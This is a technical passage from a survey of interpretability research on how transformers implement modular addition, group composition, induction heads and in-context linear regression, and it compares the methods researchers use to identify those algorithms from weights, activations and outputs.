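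Zhong and colleagues called the method of adding angles the Clock. They found that the network with fixed attention used another method, which they called the Pizza because it works inside the circle. It takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The direction of the midpoint from the centre gives half the angle of a + b, or the exact opposite direction. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, and the network can do that approximately with absolute values, since

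|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since two of them are enough for each.

The weakness of the Pizza is that the midpoint can be close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

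| Method | Score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos w(a + b − c) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos w(a + b − c) |

The extra factor in the Pizza depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, all the pairs below add up to 1, but they get different scores for the right answer:

| Pair | 4, 4 | 0, 1 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

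A network can make up for the low scores by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

The spectrum of the embeddings can't distinguish the two methods, because both start from the same circles. Zhong and colleagues therefore introduced two measures that require running the network. Distance irrelevance tests for the Pizza's extra factor. It is the amount the scores for the right answers vary among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the amount they vary overall. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as expected for the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to a small change in the embedding of a and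 to the same change in the embedding of b. The two responses match in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock.

| | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |

They also kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who knew only about the Clock might have taken 75 per cent as fairly good confirmation.

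The spectrum may also miss some networks that learned addition. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings by the strict standard Zhong and colleagues set. For networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms.

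### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. A Clock network adds angles before its MLP layer, so all pairs with the same sum should arrive there at the same point on a circle. The researchers grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group, before the ReLU. In networks with standard attention, the pairs filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The networks tested included one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock.

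They also recalculated the two diagnostic measures on many trained networks. The results for fixed and standard attention overlapped considerably, and neither measure always separated them, so neither can reliably classify a single network. But the claim that both kinds of network run the same algorithm seems too strong. Gradient symmetricity still differed substantially between them on average, and a few neurons in the standard networks contained a term that depends directly on a + b. The team itself says that attention was doing a weak version of the multiplication.

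Much of the disagreement is about how closely two procedures must match to count as one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a description broad enough to cover both. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, called a coset, and the two sets have only one number in common.

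The networks do something similar with sets that have blurred edges. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets and show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks fits this well. For most training settings, the researchers could replace the neurons' values with fitted waves without losing accuracy. Fitting waves to neurons may therefore catch some networks that a strict test for circles would miss.

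The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is like the family signatures in *Where's Crypto?*, which can recognise a Feistel cipher without identifying which one it is. A network that matches the theorem narrows down the answer one frequency at a time. The match doesn't show how the neurons combine a with b, and the Clock and the Pizza differ in that step.

### Networks that combine shuffles

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine shuffles. Five cards can be in 120 different orders, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to find that single shuffle. Shuffles and modular addition both form mathematical groups, and they proposed one algorithm for all finite groups.

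The algorithm uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each shuffle g so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa. The trace becomes 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the method that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

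Two of this group's six non-trivial basic representations accounted for practically all of the network's input weights. These were the sign representation, which has single numbers in place of matrices, and the standard representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices. Deleting the standard representation of the combined shuffle from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. However, networks with different random starting weights often learned different representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. It uses a symmetry argument to show that, in an idealised model of training, no non-trivial representation begins with an advantage.

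*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same setup and found a different algorithm. Suppose the first of two shuffles moves the card in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the card in place j to place 1. Together they move the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. Stander and colleagues found neurons that receive one number depending on i and another depending on j, and the two cancel when i = j. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases that the first neuron's ReLU cuts off, so together they compute a multiple of |i − j|. Whether the combined shuffle moves a card from one given place to another is a yes-or-no question, and the answers for all 25 pairs of places identify that shuffle. The shuffles for which the answer to a given question is yes form a coset.

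Both accounts predict the same spectrum. Any function that depends only on where one card goes is a constant plus a combination of entries from the matrices of the standard representation, so a network made of coset neurons will have the sparse spectrum that Chughtai and colleagues found. Deleting the standard representation will also break such a network, even if it never multiplies two matrices. The ablation showed that the network needed this information, but not how the network computed it.

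*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both teams described individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise account of how the neurons combine. It proposes one and tests it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. This is a stricter test than measuring how much variation a formula explains, because a wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee or none. Checking every pair of shuffles and every possible answer took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for a verifier that relied on the explanation. The explanation did not hold for some of the 100 networks, even though all were trained on the same task.

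McCracken and colleagues see the coset neurons as support for their account, because an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but their experiments covered only modular addition.

### Addition in language models

Nanda proposed finding fingerprints in toy models and then scanning real networks for them. Addition has been the best test of this proposal so far, because language models also learn to add. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found periodic patterns in how several language models represent numbers. According to a summary of their work in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, the MLP layers in a version of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used fast waves for modular arithmetic. For 27 + 38, for example,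 an estimate in the mid-sixties and a last digit of 5 are together enough to give 65.

The strongest periods in language models are 2, 5 and 10, which fit numbers written in base 10. But *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same team, showed that these periods are weak evidence of arithmetic. It found them in every language model tested, in older word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number appears in the training text. The counts probably have these periods because people write round numbers more often than others.

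They trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text and used linear probes to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than chance. In another test, they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The transformer trained on this text still had the same waves, but the probe's score fell to chance.

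Fu and colleagues prove that strong waves don't guarantee a useful representation. Their proof uses a more general version of an example based on the sum of a number's digits. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the digit sum has exactly as much power at period 10 as the last digit, because the average digit sum of numbers with the same last digit rises by 1 each time that digit does. But 13, 22 and 31 all have a digit sum of 4, so one can't recover the last digit from the digit sum.

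Nanda and colleagues have been criticized for inferring too much from spectra. The warning is fair about the spectrum alone, but their 2023 study also deleted the waves and measured how much performance suffered. A result from Fu and colleagues, who trained transformers on ordinary addition, is more troubling for the toy-model approach. When each number was a single token, the spectrum depended on the random starting weights and the training method, and often had no useful periods. When numbers were long enough to need several tokens of three digits each, the network had to add modulo 1,000 at each position, and clear periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared. Training in base 15 gave periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead. The spectral signature therefore depends on how the numbers are written as well as on the operation.

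*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, makes a more specific claim about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It models the representation of a number a as a linear combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

As a increases, the waves trace circles while the linear term a grows steadily, so the numbers lie on a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, as in the Clock. Their patching experiments indicate that the helix affects the answers. However, they included the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10, so the match was partly built in.

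Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024 after studying individual neurons in several language models. They found that many of the important neurons follow simple rules, such as firing when one of the numbers, or the answer, is in a certain range. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer gets the highest total. They called this a "bag of heuristics" and argued that it is neither memorisation nor a proper algorithm. Their account is easier to reconcile with the helix than it sounds, because a neuron that follows a simple rule, such as firing when the answer ends in 5, can also carry a wave of period 10. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem also combines many partial clues.

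*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives the clearest example of a toy model suggesting the wrong algorithm. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. When asked which month comes five months after October, Llama first adds 10 and 5 in base 10 to get 15, then converts 15 to March. Because this is modular addition, the results on small networks would suggest a Clock with a period of 12. Llama uses the same addition mechanism for hours and days, and the study traced the relevant waves to 28 neurons. The detailed analysis covers only this model and concentrates on the addition, so the conversion to a month or a day is less well understood.

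## Induction heads: from a behavioural test to a scan of the weights

Induction heads have been a better guide to language models than the addition algorithms that researchers found in toy networks, which have been a poor guide. Researchers worked out the algorithm that induction heads use in a two-layer transformer, and have since found heads that pass the same behavioural test in models with billions of parameters.

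The algorithm continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it can work even on pairs that never occurred in the training data.

### How two heads carry it out

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", in which the next token should be 0. Two heads in different layers find it:

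1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and copies the token it finds there into the residual stream.
2. The induction head, working at the last position, searches for a position whose predecessor was A. It attends to that position and copies the token there to the output.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 0 | B | 1 | A |
| Predecessor | none | A | 0 | B | 1 |
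| Is the predecessor A? | no | yes | no | no | no |

One head can't do this alone. Its attention score for a position depends only on what the residual stream holds at that position and at the current one, and position 2 initially holds only "0". Models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

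The same argument works in matrices. Write tⱼ for the encoding of the token at position j, N₁ for the previous-token head's OV matrix and M for the induction head's QK matrix. After the first head has run, position j holds tⱼ + N₁tⱼ₋₁. The induction head's score for attending from position i to position j then includes the term

tᵢᵀ M N₁ tⱼ₋₁,

which compares the current token with the predecessor of position j. Suppose this term is 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, and that nothing else affects the score. Softmax then gives position 2 a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97 per cent of the attention.

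Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2, which stores each token's position in the residual stream. An earlier head finds the first A and copies its position, 1, to the end of the sequence. The induction head adds one to this position and attends to position 2. Both methods predict 0, but a scan for one method's wiring could miss the other.

### A test with random tokens

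Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, because tracing the wiring of a large model is much harder. The head must attend to whatever followed the current token last time, which they call prefix matching. It must also copy the token it attends to. They measure these properties separately:

- **Prefix matching.** They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and run the model on the result. The score measures how much attention each token pays to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences.
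- **Copying.** They run the model on 25 random tokens and work out how much the head raises the score of the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

The test uses random tokens because ordinary text contains clues that would let a head do well by other means. For example, after "peanut", a head that attends to any earlier word that could plausibly come next might attend to "butter" without matching the previous "peanut".

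A head that spread its attention evenly would have a prefix-matching score of a few hundredths. Three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters had prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, and copying scores of 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69 respectively. The head with the low copying score helps with translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Neither score has a natural cut-off, especially in large models, so the number of induction heads depends partly on the threshold one chooses.

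In a comment published with the study, Adam Scherlis described a stricter test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Redwood team replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with the patterns that the algorithm prescribes. Removing a head damages the model's performance, and the team measured how much of that damage the replacement avoided. The ideal pattern avoided 99 per cent for the previous-token head and about 65 per cent for the induction head. Letting the induction head's pattern also match two tokens in a row avoided another 10 per cent, so the description still omitted about a quarter of what the head contributes.

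Removing heads one at a time can be misleading. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on sequences like "A 0 B 1 A", with images of written characters in place of the letters. The network reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only a point or two, and removing any other made almost no difference. Yet with only the strongest head left in that layer, accuracy was about 98 per cent. The induction heads also shared their inputs, since each of three previous-token heads could supply at least one of the strongest induction heads.

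The test needs changes for other kinds of model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so it measures attention to the next position as well as the previous one.

### Signatures in the weights

For the two heads to work together, the previous-token head has to write its information where the induction head can read it. Elhage and colleagues measure this with a composition score,

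‖M N₁‖ / (‖M‖ ‖N₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each matrix read from one direction and wrote to one direction, the score would depend only on the angle between the direction N₁ writes to and the direction M reads from. It would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. Replacing M with its transpose gives a score for the other side of the comparison, which is the one that GPT-2's second method uses.

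In their two-layer model, one first-layer head composed strongly with several second-layer heads, and these turned out to be the induction heads. (A software bug affected the original diagram of the scores, and they later published a corrected version.)

A high composition score shows only that one head can read what another writes. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), composition between the relevant heads rose gradually from about training step 2,000, but most of the change in the prefix-matching scores came after step 8,500. A scan of the weights between those steps could have flagged heads that were not yet doing much induction.

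The composition score also ignores sign. A large M N₁ might make the head attend to positions whose predecessor differs from the current token. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied their eigenvalue test for copying to this matrix as well, after expressing it in terms of tokens. One can summarise the eigenvalues λ of a matrix as

Σ λ / Σ |λ|,

which is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 would give 4/6, or about 0.67. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads by how positive their eigenvalues were for matching and for copying, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were high.

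They had first noticed these heads for their large composition scores, but they argue that the test isn't circular because a large matrix has no particular reason to have positive eigenvalues. That seems right. Even a perfect eigenvalue score isn't proof, though. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but it lowers the first token's own score.

Olsson and colleagues found that their behavioural scores agreed well with the eigenvalue measures in small models without MLP layers. This check is much harder in larger models, because MLP layers change the residual stream between heads in ways that no single matrix can describe. Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, also complicates the check. *Induction in Both Directions* used versions of its models without normalisation for its weight analysis.

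*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a network uses some directions in the residual stream far more than others, so two heads' matrices may look similar or different because of directions that hardly matter. The paper therefore weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This makes the comparison more meaningful but requires running the network.

### MAPS: reading a head through the vocabulary

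*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extends the copying test to many other operations. Its method, MAPS, multiplies a head's OV matrix by the model's embedding matrix on one side and its output matrix on the other. The product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France".

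To search for an operation, MAPS needs a list of word pairs that illustrate it, such as countries and their capitals. For each pair, it checks whether the second word's entry is among the highest in the first word's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. If at least 15 per cent of the pairs pass, Elhelo and Geva count the head as implementing the operation. That threshold is far above chance, since in a random matrix for 50,000 tokens a given word would be in the top 10 only 0.02 per cent of the time.

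They tested six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B, for 20 operations, including copying, translating into French or Spanish, forming the past tense and finding a word's first letter. To check the results against behaviour, they gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which words each head promoted. For most operations in Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights and from the prompts had a correlation between 0.71 and 0.95 when each head could attend only to the word in question. The correlation was weaker for a few operations, such as matching products to companies (0.46). With normal attention, the correlation for finding a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, so the surrounding text can change what a head does.

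Elhelo and Geva also switched off the heads that MAPS had matched to an operation, up to 150 of them in most models. In one model, this had the following effects on accuracy:

| Operation | All heads active | Without matched heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

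Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "bigger" from "big", lowered that accuracy from 92 to 63 per cent, so at least some of those heads have other uses.

Researchers can also use MAPS without specifying a pattern in advance. Elhelo and Geva took the strongest entries in each head's matrix and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern it found. They got descriptions for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One pattern, going from a day to a month or a month to a year, was new to them.

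The method has a serious limitation for finding induction heads. It uses only the OV matrix, which can look identical in an induction head and in a head that copies from other positions.

### A measure of distance, and the base rate

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, looks at the QK matrix instead. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which makes this matrix depend on the distance d between two tokens. Write M(d) for the matrix at distance d. Bento's measure ρ is the average of

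‖M(d) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖²

over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. A head with a low ρ gives nearly the same score to a pair of tokens however far apart they are. Induction heads should have a low ρ, because they need to recognise a match at any distance.

Bento compared ρ with behavioural induction scores in four models. The correlations below are between the heads' ranks on the two measures:

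| Model | Correlation | Range of ρ that contains the ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is certainly not sufficient, since a head could match tokens at any distance for some other purpose, but four models seem too few to establish that it is necessary.

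The correlations are impressive for a measure that needs no data, but they are little help in judging how well a scan would work. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, ten of which are induction heads, and all ten are in the lowest 30 per cent on this measure. A scan that flagged that 30 per cent would find all ten along with 290 other heads, so its recall would be 100 per cent but its precision only about 3 per cent. Choosing heads at random would give a precision of 1 per cent. If the ten were all in the lowest 7 per cent, as in TinyLlama, flagging that 7 per cent would give a precision of about 14 per cent.

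Even these figures are optimistic, because Bento set each range after finding out where the induction heads were. Someone scanning a new model would have to guess the cut-off. ρ would also save little work as a first filter, since a single run on repeated random tokens shows the attention patterns of every head. Bento suggests combining ρ with other quantities from the weights, which could help if they misclassify different heads. The same base rate applies when a language model searches raw weights for such heads.

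A base rate of 1 per cent is fairly realistic. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted 11 induction heads among the 384 heads in Pythia 410M and three among the 256 in OLMo 1B. But the count depends on the threshold. Pythia 1B had three induction heads at Xu's usual threshold and 11 at a looser one. Training data probably matters too. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit in a model with three million parameters by giving some parts of the training text more or less weight.

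### Methods that also use activations

Xu proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Rank the heads by how varied their outputs are across many inputs, added up over the course of training. A head that always writes in the same direction scores 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over 20 directions scores 20.
2. Measure where each head attends, and keep those that attend to the token after the earlier occurrence at least 50 times as much as an even spread would predict.
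3. Remove the remaining heads together, and compare the effect with removing random heads from the same layers.

Only the first step is spectral, and it uses activations, so it isn't a weight signature. It was also weak at finding induction heads. In Pythia 410M, its top 30 heads included three of the 11 induction heads, while a random choice would have found about one. Xu acknowledges that the first step only detects specialised heads in general, and recommends applying the second step, which is much the same test as prefix matching, to every head.

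The third step is more informative. Xu tested three models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each with one pair to remember. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Model | All heads active | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
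| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing the previous-token heads left the models unable to do the task, as the two-head algorithm predicts. However, the models were bad at the task to begin with, and OLMo's 1 per cent is only 20 correct answers. The random comparison was also unstable. In a version of the test that removed more heads, removing one random set raised Pythia 1B's accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, while the average for eight other sets was 8 per cent. Xu could not find the cause.

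In parameter decomposition, researchers try to break a weight matrix into simpler pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A matrix can be split in many ways, so *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the model's activations to choose among them. The paper splits each of the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces.

They then examined a known induction head, part of a larger circuit that tracks names, on a sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice. One piece on the query side, which determines what the head searches for, was active on names. Another on the key side, which determines what the head can find, was active on tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern.

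This fits the algorithm, because the key-side piece carries information about the preceding token. But the algorithm has to distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary", and "follows a name" applies to both. Cao and colleagues say that a finer decomposition may be necessary. Their method does seem to work on larger models. In one test, a language model was shown five examples and had to pick the one that didn't belong with a given piece of a Qwen-3-8B matrix. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time with their pieces and 22 per cent of the time with pieces from the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

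### What induction heads do in large models

The behavioural test shows that a head can copy random sequences, but the head may mainly do something else in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They define in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they measure it by comparing the model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th.

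The evidence comes from 34 models. Those with more than one layer went through a short period early in training when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When a change to the architecture made induction heads form earlier or later, the improvement came earlier or later too. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads also removed much of the in-context learning.

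The evidence for large models is weaker, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. It is mostly correlational, because removing heads from their full-scale models would have taken too much computation. Other pairs of cooperating heads might form during the same period and contribute more to in-context learning, and the timing alone can't rule this out. Oddly, removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning as they measured it, probably because it made the models worse at predictions they could otherwise make without the context.

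It is also unclear how well "copying" describes what these heads do. One head that passed the random-token test also handled lists such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words. At each colon, it gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads may match similar items in general, and that exact repetition is the simplest case. A head can also have unrelated roles. Xu found one in Pythia 410M that attended mainly to the first token of the text, but removing that head alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test.

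A model could also have several mechanisms for copying. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether common and rare tokens use different ones. They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models with tokens from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed sample, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. But connections found for one range also helped with the others, and activations from different ranges were interchangeable when swapped. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most ranges were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences came from the search method, which has to select from many connections that work equally well. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and they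 did not look for differences within individual heads.

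## Learning from examples in the prompt: identifying an algorithm by its outputs

Induction heads continue sequences that have already appeared in the prompt. Transformers can also work out a rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case. If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) followed by 3, a suitably trained model will predict 6 without any change to its weights. This is a regression problem, and statisticians have several standard algorithms for it. Researchers can run each algorithm on the same examples and compare its predictions with the transformer's, much as Aligot compares a program's outputs with those of a reference cipher.

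In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set up the test that many later studies adapted. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on randomly generated prompts. Each input x was a list of 20 numbers, and each output was a weighted sum of them, y = w · x. The 20 coefficients in w stayed the same within a prompt but changed from one prompt to the next, so the model couldn't memorise them.

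### The candidate algorithms

When each input is a single number, the only coefficient is w, the slope of a line through the origin. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 3), no such line passes through both points, so an algorithm has to find one that comes close.

Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error:

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 8/5 = 1.6.

Ridge regression also penalises large coefficients, which helps when the outputs are noisy. It adds a number λ to the denominator, so λ = 1 gives 8/6, or about 1.33.

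Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually w = 0, and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the total squared error, each step adds

η Σ(y − wx)x = η(8 − 5w),

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2, the first step gives 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is exactly the least-squares answer.

Least squares requires a division, or a matrix inverse when there are several coefficients. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent in effect carries out this division through repeated multiplication and addition. Newton-type methods do the same in fewer steps. To find 1/5, the iterative Newton method starts with a guess m and replaces it with 2m − 5m². The slope is then 8m. Starting from m = 0.1, it compares with gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 as follows:

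| Estimate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Newton | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.594 | 1.59998 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer. The third, fourth and fifth estimates from Newton's method match those gradient descent reaches after 4, 8 and 16 steps. Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only the slope of the error, and Newton's method is second-order because it also uses the curvature.

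### Inputs that separate the candidates

On the data above, least squares and one gradient step with η = 0.2 make the same prediction for every new input, so no query can tell them apart. They do differ on the following two-variable data: the input (1, 0) has the output 1, and the input (1, 1) has the output 3. Least squares finds the coefficients (1, 2), which fit both examples. One gradient step from zero gives

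η[1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)] = η(4, 3),

or (0.8, 0.6) with η = 0.2. No learning rate can turn (4, 3) into (1, 2), but the two methods still agree on some queries:

| New input | Least squares | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.6 |
| (7, −1) | 5 | 5 |

A network that outputs 5 for the last query could be using either method. A test input is informative only if the candidate methods give different outputs for it. The researcher also has to keep each candidate's settings fixed across prompts. With one variable, for example, a single gradient step would always match least squares if the researcher chose a new learning rate for every prompt.

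A hash function is easier to identify by its outputs than a regression algorithm. MD5 and SHA-1 give different outputs for practically every input, and neither has a learning rate to adjust. Regression algorithms all approximate the same correct answer, so the better a network performs, the harder it is to tell which algorithm it resembles. The network's outputs also match the algorithm's only approximately.

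Output comparisons did rule out some candidates. After 40 examples, the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had an error of 0.0006, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, while least squares was exact. Another method they tried estimates the coefficients by averaging the products yx. The formula in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that this amounts to a single gradient step from zero. This method did far worse than the transformer, so the transformer must have been doing something more sophisticated.

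In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) chose prompts on which reasonable methods can make different predictions. With eight coefficients and fewer than eight examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly. Least squares conventionally picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, and a 16-layer transformer made nearly the same predictions. This ruled out nearest-neighbour methods and a single gradient step, but not gradient descent with many steps, which reaches the same set if it starts from zero.

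With added noise, the transformer's predictions followed ridge regression, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. That is the best possible predictor for these problems, so the match shows that training worked but is little evidence of how the network gets its answer. Models with one layer were closest to one gradient step, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with at least eight matched least squares. The models closest to ridge regression could be doing unfinished gradient descent, since in the one-variable example a gradient step with η = 1/6 gives the same 1.33 as ridge regression.

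### Hand-built weights and intermediate values

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote weights that make one attention layer perform exactly one gradient step. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and put each example's input and output in the same vector. The layer multiplies the new input by each example's input to get a score, then adds up the examples' outputs in proportion to their scores. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) and a new input of 3, the scores are 3 and 6. The sum is 2 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 24, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 4.8. A slope of 1.6 gives the same prediction, but the layer never computes the slope.

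Akyürek and colleagues built more complicated networks for gradient descent and ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer model to see whether it would learn the same weights they had built by hand. The two sets of weights matched after a simple rescaling, and a network using their average performed equally well. The trained layer also made the same mistakes as gradient descent, doing badly on inputs larger than those used in training because the learning rate was too high for them.

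This is the best identification of a textbook algorithm in this line of work, because the weights, predictions and failures all match the algorithm. It is also the least surprising, because *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that, for a single layer of linear attention on such data, the weights with the lowest possible error implement one gradient step.

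Models with more layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every layer:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

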